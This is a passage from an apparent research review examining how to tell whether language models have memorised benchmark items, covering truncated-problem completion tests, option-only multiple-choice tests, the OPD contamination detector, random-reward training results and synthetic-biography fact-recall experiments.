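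| LiveMathBench | 60% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 40% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The completion rates are better evidence about memorization than the answer scores. Qwen correctly answered only 7% of the LiveMathBench problems when given the full text, so its 2% on truncated problems is weak evidence about whether it had memorized them. Llama's low answer scores on MATH-500 are also weak evidence, because it could answer few of the complete problems in this plain-text format.

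Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and got lower figures. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 41.2% of the problems and answered 44.4% correctly. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of the procedure, but it is large in both studies.

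When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each problem, it answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, but only 20.2% when they put the fragments into its chat format. The chat format presents the fragment as a finished message from a user, which probably makes the model less likely to continue it.

### Endings that a model can guess

The AIME 2025 problems are newer than Qwen2.5. When given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reproduced the ending of 5 of the 30, and Llama reproduced 3. Neither model reproduced any endings when given only the first 60% or 40%.

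Across seven models and the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, *How Much Is Left Matters* reports that models restored the missing text exactly in 8.6% of cases when given the first 80% of a problem, and in none when given 60% or 40%. It suggests this is because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is missing after the first 80%.

The zero at 60% doesn't apply directly to MATH-500, where the problems are often very short. Cutting them at 60% leaves eight words or fewer in 36% of cases, and cutting at 80% does so in 73%. Llama's results on the same problems are a better guide to how many endings a model can guess. Guessing at Llama's rate could account for about a quarter of Qwen's restorations at 80%, but almost none at 40%, where Llama restored 0.6% and Qwen 39.2%.

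Another way to allow for guessing is to discount endings that unrelated models also complete well. *How Much Is Left Matters* did this for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting close matches as well as exact ones. Whichever cut it used, 10% to 12% of MATH-500 problems still stood out. No model from the other three families it tested exceeded 3.4%.

### Rebuilding the question, then answering it

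Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 273 of the 500 MATH-500 problems and answered 268 correctly. It usually seems to rebuild the question first and then answer it. In that case it has learned both the question and the answer, as expected after pre-training on web pages that print problems with their solutions.

A model that has rebuilt the question could still calculate the answer, but a published example from AIME 2024 makes this unlikely for at least some problems. The task is to count the triples of non-negative whole numbers that satisfy two equations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 40% of the problem, which stops before either equation. It supplied both, including the totals 300 and 6,000,000, and proposed a program to search the possible values. It then wrote the correct answer, "601", as the program's output. The program had not been run, and the search would cover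 tens of thousands of combinations, so the model had probably memorised the answer.

The model couldn't always answer the problems it could complete. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, it restored 17 of 30 endings but gave only 4 correct answers, so it got at least 13 of the restored problems wrong. Some of those endings were easy to guess, but it restored only 5 endings on AIME 2025, which suggests that most weren't. Question-only training had a similar result in Yax and colleagues' experiment, where the model could predict the puzzles but not solve them.

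### Correct answers without an exact restoration

Wu and colleagues report totals, not results for each problem, but the totals show the minimum number of correct answers each model gave without restoring the exact question. Given 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 196 problems exactly and answered 206 correctly, so at least 10 correct answers followed an inexact restoration. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B restored 41 and answered 92, so the minimum is 51. Its real number is probably higher, since it would have got some of the restored problems wrong.

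Many of these may be near misses, because a continuation that changes one word or symbol fails the exact-match test but can still pose the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B's continuations from the first 40% of each problem scored 50 out of 100 for word overlap with the missing text, compared with 32 for Llama's. Its exact restorations account for only about a third of that lead.

Luck must play some part, because a continuation counts as correct if it contains the right number, however the model arrived at it. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-7B gave 4 correct answers out of 100 when shown 40% of each problem, though it restored the missing text of none. Longer fragments may already determine the answer. Some MATH-500 problems, for example, end with an instruction to express the answer as a common fraction, which a model doesn't need in order to solve them.

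The model may instead have tied the answer to the opening words, so that it can give the answer without first reproducing the rest of the question. That would be a stronger version of knowing an answer without knowing the question, because the model wouldn't have the full question in its input. We can't tell from the published totals whether this happens. Finding out would require reading the continuations for cases where the model wrote a different problem and then gave the original problem's answer.

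### Is Qwen simply better at mathematics?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 8B, which might help it complete fragments that already contain the important numbers. But mathematical skill can't explain how it supplied the missing numbers 300 and 6,000,000. If that skill were enough to restore missing text, Qwen should also have restored some AIME 2025 problems from the first 60% of their text.

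Qwen2.5-Math-7B's advantage in finishing questions does not extend to every kind of question. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 12.5% of the endings, while a Llama model restored 19.9%.

The table compares models on MATH-500 in the same plain-text format. Wu and colleagues list no completion rates for two of them.

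| Model | Correct from the whole problem | Correct from 60% | Restored from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 31.8% | – |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 74.0% | 49.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.0% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6% | 15.0% | – |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at complete problems and much worse at truncated ones. The two versions of Qwen3-14B solved the same share of complete problems, but the base model restored almost six times as many truncated ones as the other version. So a model's skill at solving complete problems is a poor predictor of how it will do on truncated ones.

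One weakness of these comparisons is that fine-tuned models learn to reply to a message and may not try to continue it. Qwen3-14B probably hasn't forgotten most of the problems that its base version can recite. An evaluator with access only to the fine-tuned model could easily have underestimated its exposure to them.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is also a better baseline for answers than the base Llama model, which could answer almost nothing. The Instruct model scored 15.0%, which suggests that a moderately capable model can answer a fair number of incomplete problems, whether by inference, luck or some memory of its own. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored far higher, at 53.6%.

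### Random rewards and fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which ignore whether its answers are right, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. If the gain came from Qwen's mathematical skill instead, they argued, random rewards should also help on problems it had never seen.

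To test this, they wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It joins whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, with 1 to 20 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. A two-step problem might be 7² + 30/4 − 12, which equals 44.5. Because many answers have long decimals, an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive, so they used a graded one. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

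r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. An answer of 44 to the problem above would earn about 0.74.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems, and eventually beat the best of its 16 attempts from before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. With reversed rewards, performance collapsed.

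This is good evidence that Qwen's mathematical skill doesn't make random rewards work on every kind of mathematics. But it isn't direct evidence about truncated problems, because a randomly generated expression has no ending for the model to remember. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in testing long arithmetic and using a graded reward, and either difference could change how the model responds to random rewards.

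Part of the gain on MATH-500 may come from formatting. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its chat format and 72.2% without it. That difference is about as large as the gain from random rewards, and Wu and colleagues think much of the apparent improvement comes from the model adapting to the format.

Later experiments weaken the inference that gains from random rewards come from memory. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints on freshly generated arithmetic problems with random rewards. Checkpoints from pre-training improved little. But one checkpoint from mid-training, the next stage, which uses more task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. The effect was erratic across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, of which only three gained more than 10 points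 on average and at least one got worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards mainly help models that are already strong. They saw clear gains on MATH-500 in a Llama model that had learned from a reasoning model's outputs, but not in a weaker Qwen mathematics model that may have trained on the benchmark. They also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base and the reasoning model it learned from, so memory could explain its gains. The Qwen result suggests that exposure to the benchmark isn't enough for random rewards to help. The truncated questions Qwen2.5 restored are therefore better evidence that it trained on MATH-500 than its response to random rewards.

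This kind of training can also change the traces of a question and its answer in opposite directions. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for incorrect answers. The model became better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers from their questions, but worse at predicting the full texts, including the questions. Llama and OLMo 2 became worse at predicting both.

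### Models that trained on a problem but can't finish it

Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern in the base versions of Qwen3, the next generation. Given the first 60% of each LiveMathBench problem, Qwen3-14B-Base restored none of the problems and answered 4% of them, far below its MATH-500 results. Tu and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models of several sizes on MATH-500. Given 60% of each problem, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) restored 6.4% of the problems and the largest (30 billion) restored 45.6%. If these models were trained on much the same text, the smallest had been trained on most of the same problems as the largest but could restore few of them.

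OLMo 2 can be checked more directly because its training data are public. *How Much Is Left Matters* searched these data for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found matches for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Yet the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored low when Yan and colleagues tested whether it could complete truncated problems. It seems to have trained on many of these problems and still been unable to complete them. Llama's completion rate of 3.8% is therefore weak evidence that Llama never trained on MATH-500.

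## Choosing the right option when the question is removed

In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can delete the whole question instead of truncating it. In this option-only test, the model sees only the options and has to pick the correct one. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time.

Many models do much better than that. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six benchmarks with 17 open base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. In one benchmark, HellaSwag, a model reads the start of an everyday scene or a how-to text and picks the ending that fits. InternLM-2.5-7B picked the right ending for 89.2% of the items with the start and 74.9% without it. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% without the questions on four of the six benchmarks. Cao and colleagues left out chat models because they may refuse to answer without a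 question.

On MMLU, almost every model kept more than half of its normal score without the questions, but a low-scoring model could do this by guessing. LLaMA-2-7B scored about 43% with the questions, and guessing among four options would score about 25%.

### Shuffling and replacing the options

Cao and colleagues tested three explanations. The simplest is that a model prefers options in a certain position, such as B, and the right answers happen to be there. When they shuffled the options, the scores hardly changed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average over all models went from 38.4% to 38.2%. Position preference therefore explains very little. A model that had memorised only the letter of the right answer would also have done worse after the shuffle, so any memorisation that helped must have been of the answer's text.

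Another explanation is that right answers tend to be popular phrases, which a model would choose whatever the alternatives were. To test this, Cao and colleagues kept each right answer and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong answers to other questions in the same benchmark. The table shows Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks when it saw only the options.

| Benchmark | Original wrong options | Replaced wrong options |
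|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.8% | 35.3% |
| C-Eval | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| CMMLU | 43.9% | 30.7% |

The scores stayed above 25%, perhaps because of popularity, but most of the advantage over guessing disappeared. Cao and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised particular combinations of options during training and so needed the original four options to find the answer.

The same drop would occur if the models had memorised nothing and were inferring the question from the options. The options for a question usually share a topic. Replacing three of them removes that clue along with any memorised combination, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

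The results by subject fit poorly with the memory explanation. All the models scored close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or true/false statements. MMLU's algebra and history questions circulate in the same public dataset, so a model that trained on one set probably trained on the other. Sets of true/false options look much alike, which could make a memorised item hard to recognise, but this applies less to sets of four numbers.

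### Training on the test items

Cao and colleagues then deliberately trained a model on the test items from 15 subjects in a benchmark and used 15 other subjects from it as a control.

| Model and benchmark | Subjects | Option-only accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | Trained | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | Untrained | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU | Trained | 33.3% | 62.9% |
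| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU | Untrained | 32.0% | 34.4% |

Training on an item makes a model much more likely to pick its answer from the options alone. But LLaMA-2-7B also gained almost 9 points on MMLU subjects it had not trained on. It can't have memorised those answers during this training, so it must have learned something more general, such as the test's format or how right options tend to differ from wrong ones. Some of the 32-point gain on the trained subjects may also come from this general learning, and some from learning facts about those subjects. Testing the model on held-out questions from the same subjects would have been a stricter control.

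In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of test items and found correlations above 0.9 between the number of items and the models' accuracy when they saw only the answer options. This adds little, because if models score higher on items they were trained on, their accuracy over the whole benchmark has to rise as the share of those items grows.

Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of high option-only scores, but their experiments show only that contamination can produce such scores. They did not know which test items the 17 released models had trained on, so they could not check whether those were the items the models answered without the question. The deliberately trained models scored close to the highest-scoring released models, but a different cause could have produced similar scores in the released models.

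### OPD and its validation

Cao and colleagues turned the option-only test into a detector called OPD. It shuffles an item's options four times, asks the model to choose the answer each time without showing it the question, and flags the item as contaminated if the model is right at least T times.

To validate it, they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag items and mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items as the clean set. The table gives recall, precision and their harmonic mean, the F1 score. The share of clean items flagged can be calculated from recall and precision. The last column gives the share OPD would flag if the model guessed independently each time.

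| T | Recall | Precision | F1 | Clean items flagged | Flagged if guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.7% | 76.4% | 0.802 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 83.0% | 0.797 | 16% | 5% |
| 4 | 58.3% | 92.1% | 0.714 | 5% | 0.4% |

The best F1 is 0.802, at T = 2. Flagging all 10,000 items would give 0.667, and the older detector that Cao and colleagues used as a baseline reached 0.558. But at T = 2, OPD would flag about a quarter of a benchmark even for a model that had never trained on it and was guessing every answer.

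The choice of datasets is a more serious problem. Every contaminated item came from HellaSwag and every clean one from MMLU, so OPD could score well just by telling the two datasets apart. LLaMA-2-7B may have learned from its 5,000 training items what a right HellaSwag ending looks like, which would help it on HellaSwag items it had never seen.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this kind of learning in *HellaSwag*. They trained BERT on only the endings from SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, in which people had written the right endings and a language model had written the wrong ones. On separate validation items, BERT picked the right ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% when it also had the context. Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag with wrong endings chosen to fool BERT, but LLaMA-2-7B is much stronger and may find differences between right and wrong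 endings that BERT missed.

The experiment on MMLU subjects gives a rough idea of how much the choice of datasets matters. Suppose a detector flags every item that the model answers correctly in a single option-only attempt. In the HellaSwag and MMLU mixture, this rule had an F1 of 0.757. In the MMLU experiment, it would flag 63.1% of items from the trained subjects and 36.5% of items from the untrained ones. With groups of equal size, that gives an F1 of about 0.63, slightly worse than flagging everything. The training runs may have differed in other ways, but detection within one benchmark is clearly harder than OPD's validation suggests.

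Cao and colleagues also used OPD to prune the benchmarks, removing items that it flagged for the 17 models. Scores on HellaSwag fell by an average of 22.8 points. The researchers take this drop as a sign of how much answer bias had affected the original scores, but pruning would lower scores even without contamination, because it removes items whose options lead models to the right answer and keeps those whose options mislead them. If 17 models guessed independently and a single flag was enough to remove an item, fewer than 1% of items would remain.

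### Working out the missing question

Suppose the scarf question came with the options €5, €10, €210 and €215. A model that knows the bat-and-ball problem could notice that €5 and €215 add up to €220, as do €10 and €210. Without having seen the question, it could then infer that two things cost €220 together and that one costs €210 more than the other. It would still have to guess whether the question asked for the price of the cheaper or the more expensive one, but it would have two options to choose from instead of four.

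This rival explanation comes from *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), which tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter.

They first tested for memorisation. They kept each question but made the options useless, by leaving them blank, removing them or filling all four with the right answer, and asked the models for the correct letter. The models almost never beat the baseline, and when they did, it was only barely. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters. It does not rule out the kind of memory Cao and colleagues propose, because a model that remembers the text of an answer can't use it to choose between four identical options.

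The 2024 study also found that models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so they were using relations between the options as well as the appeal of each one. The study then had LLaMA-2 70B write a question to fit each set of ARC options and answer that question. In a sample of 43 cases where it chose the right answer and its question made sense for the options, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original, compared with none when it chose a wrong answer.

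Newer models are better at choosing the right option without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues also read three models' written reasoning and picked out the cases where a model had guessed the question. When the model's answer was right, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 9% and 13%. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, though these models' reasoning passed several checks of whether it did.

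The models often identified the question, but these matches don't show how they did it. Training on an item would also make its question easier to guess. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such leakage, though none of the guesses repeated the original wording exactly. This is only slight evidence against recall, because the models were reasoning in their own words and could have paraphrased a question they had memorized.

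### Wrong options that give themselves away

A model can also find the right option without any idea of what the question is if the wrong options are bad enough. HellaSwag is the clearest case. People wrote its right endings, and the early model GPT-1 wrote the wrong ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in the public validation set. Gemini found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them, including one about "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". At least one wrong ending had grammar or spelling errors in 68.6% of items, while the right ending had them in 24.1%.

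Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten models by calculating the average log-probability of the tokens in each ending. This method scores each ending separately, so a model can't use the other endings to infer the missing text. Removing the start of the item still left about 68% of predictions unchanged on average. All ten models gave the right answer to the same 18% of items without seeing the start.

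Many of the unchanged predictions were wrong. Chizhov and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination is not the main cause, since memorised answers should be right. The wrong predictions do show that the models often prefer an ending for reasons other than memory, but some of the right predictions could still come from memory. Chizhov and colleagues also point out that the effect appears in models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, but such data can contain test items too.

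HellaSwag makes memory especially hard to rule out because many of its right endings come from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. A model trained on the original article has seen the start followed by the right ending, even if it never saw the HellaSwag item. Wei and colleagues found that models come to prefer a sentence they have seen a few times over an alternative with the same meaning. Training on wikiHow could therefore raise option-only scores even if the training data contains no copy of the benchmark.

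A model can also work out the answer from how the options relate to each other. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, explaining that it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. A model that had memorised "car engine" would also have lost its answer after this change, so the main evidence that Gemini picked the odd one out is the reason it gave.

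*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common shortcuts are, using up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Three strong models answered each item from the options alone and guessed the missing question. An item counted as having a shortcut if most of the models chose the right option but the guessed question did not match the original. By this measure, 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of MMLU items had shortcuts. Every HellaSwag item also broke at least two of 19 rules educators use for writing multiple-choice questions.

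The models could answer 83% of items in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from the options alone. *BenchMarker* excluded cases where a model's guess at the missing question matched the original, after which only 6% still counted as shortcuts. It treats the excluded cases as largely harmless because the models seem to have inferred the question and then answered it. But its web searches found exact or near-exact copies of 47% of TruthfulQA items, and a model may have recognised those questions from their options instead of inferring them.

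The same searches found copies of 45% of MMLU items but almost no HellaSwag items. If copies on the web were the main cause of high option-only scores, the effect should be stronger on MMLU, but Cao and colleagues found it strongest on HellaSwag. This supports the view that HellaSwag's poorly written wrong endings explain much of the effect. The evidence isn't decisive, because the searches missed many copies that human checkers could find, and developers can download HellaSwag as a dataset, so a model could be trained on its items even if they weren't on any web page.

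### Testing on items that no model has seen

New test items avoid the problem of unknown training data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used them to study why models can answer correctly when part of the question is missing. In their task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On MNLI, a well-known benchmark for this task, models still do quite well after an evaluator deletes all the nouns. The models may remember the items, or they may rely on the writers' habits, such as using words like "not" and "never" in contradictions.

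Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of their eight language models to have trained on them. Two other models wrote second sentences, and volunteers checked the results. This produced 168 items in the style of MNLI and 148 written under instructions to avoid MNLI's best-known giveaways. When the nouns were removed, the models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the others. Every model kept more on the MNLI-style items. Exposure can't explain this difference, since the models had seen neither set. However, the items written to avoid giveaways were also longer, so giveaways were not the only difference between the sets.

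They also searched OLMo 2's public training data for the first sentences of items in MNLI and a harder benchmark. Models handled missing nouns no better on items whose first sentence appeared in that data. Complete copies of items were too rare for a similar comparison, so this shows only that exposure to part of an item made no clear difference.

The method would also work for option-only tests, although removing a question isn't the same as removing nouns. After the model's training, an evaluator could write new items in the same way as an existing benchmark's and remove the questions from both sets. If a model scored 50% on the old options and 45% on equally difficult new ones, exposure would explain about 5 points at most. The other 20 points above the 25% expected from guessing would come from clues in the options.

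### When a right choice points to exposure

Picking the right answer without seeing the question is evidence of exposure only to the extent that the options don't reveal the answer. A right ending in HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence, since the model may have just avoided three bad ones. A right choice among four arbitrary numbers would be stronger evidence, especially if the model kept making it after the options were shuffled several times. Singh's programming tasks, whose answers depended on invented facts, come close to ruling out guessing from the options alone.

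The evaluator can also ask the model to write out the missing question. The options often reveal the question's topic and sometimes its meaning, but rarely its exact wording. As with truncated problems, an exact match on a long, distinctive question would therefore be strong evidence of exposure. A paraphrase is much weaker evidence, because capable models can often infer one from the options.

A wrong choice is weak evidence that a model has not trained on a question. LLaMA-2-7B chose wrong on 37% of the items in the MMLU subjects it had trained on when it was shown only the options.

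## Answering questions from facts never posed as questions

A model can also answer a question it never saw in training if it learned the fact from another kind of text. For example, a model trained on a shop's price list that gives a hat's price as €5 might give that price when asked. To show that this happens, an experimenter must know that the question was absent from the training data, which is hard to establish for a model trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography or from that same question with its answer. Deleting the question and retraining wouldn't rule out the second possibility, because a French or ungrammatical version could remain. They therefore used invented people, so they controlled everything their models could learn about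 those people.

### Questions about half the people

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100,000 people a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus the city of the employer's headquarters. Each person's biography stated these facts in six sentences, each using one of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later says that she spent her early years in Princeton. The name appears only in the first sentence. The matching question is "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and only an exact answer counts as correct.

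In one study, researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of a group of people and questions about half of them, then asked the models about the other half. In some runs, they mixed the training questions with the biographies from the start. In others, they trained on the biographies first and used the questions for fine-tuning.

| When the questions came | Biographies of each person | Correct on held-out people |
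|---|---|---|
| Mixed in with the biographies | One | 86.6% |
| Afterwards | One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Afterwards | One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Afterwards | Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Afterwards | One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Afterwards | Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

A model can answer a question correctly without having seen it. Mixed training still gave 77.7% accuracy with more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

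However, the models had trained on the same six questions about other people, so only the name was new. LogProber gives little weight to a few surprising tokens, so it might well classify such a question as familiar even though it was never in the training data.

In mixed training, the model first learned the answers about the training half from the questions, and only later learned to connect the other half's biographies with answers. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying past exam papers to pass a test. They used about eight question entries for every two biographies, and a higher share of questions improved the held-out scores. Ordinary pretraining data contains far less question-and-answer text. Stack Exchange, for example, supplied 2% of the tokens for the first Llama models.

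### Why a memorised biography can yield no answer

The models that scored 9.7% had memorised the biographies. They correctly predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time, and after full fine-tuning they answered nearly every question about the training half. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed to answer questions about the held-out people.

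The explanation lies in what comes before each fact. When the employer's name appears in a biography, the model has already processed five other things, so training raises

log p(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, subject)

but answering the question depends on

log p(employer | a question containing the name)

If a person's biography always has the same words in the same order, the model can predict the employer from any earlier text that identifies the biography, such as the birth date combined with the university. Training does not penalise the model for failing to connect the employer with the name, but the name is the only clue in the question.

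The models got 33% of birth dates right, which fits this explanation because only the name comes before the birth date. They averaged about 5% on the other five facts, and a model could get more than half of that average just by always answering "New York" when asked for the employer's city.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's final layer at several points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. With five shuffled rewordings, it was almost always right from the start, when the model had processed little more than the person's name. Shuffling can put any fact straight after the person's name, so the name is the only clue that is always available for predicting the fact.

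A fact doesn't need several wordings if the training data states enough other facts in varied ways. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. Well-known people have many biographies on the web, so a model trained on them could learn to retrieve facts about someone whose biography appears in only one form.

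In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models already pretrained on ordinary text. They used 10,000 invented people and replaced the subject and the employer's city with a job and a blood type. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on held-out people, with the facts in the order the biographies gave them.

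| Fact | Biographies, then questions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both models could complete at least 97% of the facts in the biographies. When the questions came after the biographies, accuracy fell steadily the further a fact was from the person's name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation predicts. Blood type is an exception, but it has only eight possible values, so a random guess is right one time in eight.

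Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to a mismatch inside the model. They compared the internal representation the model forms just before stating a fact in the biography with the one it forms when answering the question. For jobs, the two were similar for 76% of people after mixed training and for 20% when the questions came afterwards. Recall usually failed where the two differed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose which part of the representation to compare partly by how well it separated successes from failures.

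A simpler test supports the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a shortened biography with only the name and the start of the job sentence, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". A classifier that predicted the job from the model's final layer kept 82% of its full-biography accuracy after mixed training, but only 48% when the model was trained on the questions after the biographies. The model trained in two stages depended much more on the sentences between the name and the job.

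### Facts memorised through a meaningless token

These results might suggest that learning a fact by rote in a single form makes it useless for answering questions. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found otherwise. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, and trained it in two phases:

1. The model memorised 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as "mother" and "author". A new token with no meaning stood for the relation, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". This phase went through the facts 20 times.
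2. The model trained once on half of the facts in the form of an ordinary prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with the answer as the target.

The researchers then asked about the facts using ten other wordings for each relation. Accuracy was 36% after the memorising phase and 76% after the short second phase. The scoring was lenient, because they counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

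The probability of the exact answer is a stricter measure. For facts left out of the second phase, it rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the practised wording, but only from about 0 to 0.17 with other wordings. The model did not become more likely to give the memorised names when prompted about unrelated relations, so it wasn't simply naming Cody Ross whenever Gene Finley came up.

More repetition helped even after the facts seemed fully learned. After six passes over the "author" facts, the model could complete every one from its token, and the second phase then brought accuracy on new wordings to 89%. With 20 passes instead of six, accuracy rose to 98% and the average probability of the answer rose from 0.41 to 0.69. After those 20 passes, the model reached 76% on new wordings by practising one wording on a single fact eight times. The method also worked in the seven other models tested, which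 had up to 14 billion parameters, and for questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after practice in English.

Wu and colleagues' facts transferred even though each had only one form, as did the biographies that yielded 9.7%. The most likely reason is that only the name and the token came before the answer, so the model had no birth date or university to rely on. In that respect, all their facts resembled the birth dates in the biographies, which Llama 3.2 recalled well when questions came afterwards. Starting from a pretrained model probably helped too.

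The token itself mattered, because when Wu and colleagues trained on pairs of names with nothing in between, the second phase no longer made the facts available. The isolated translations described earlier failed in a related way, since the model had stored the answers without linking them to what an evaluator would ask. A biography or a memorised association at least pairs the answer with the name that the question will use.

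### Facts a model can recall but not combine

Some questions require two facts to answer. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 facts at a time from a biomedical and an academic database. They wrote each fact as a question and trained the models to predict only the answer. Before this training, the models knew only 4% to 6% of the facts.

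In one example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining them.

The models scored far higher, 77% to 98%, when a question asked what two things had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. But a model can often answer such a question by recalling which protein carries just one of the drugs, because that protein is also the answer.

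Dai and colleagues argue that the model has the facts but in the wrong layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they suspect that early or late layers store the fact while the middle layers combine facts. They copied the model's representation of the starting item ("embryo" in the example) from one layer to another and let the model continue. On the biomedical questions, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's chained accuracy from 11% to 54%. Copying in the representation from an unrelated question raised it to only 18%.

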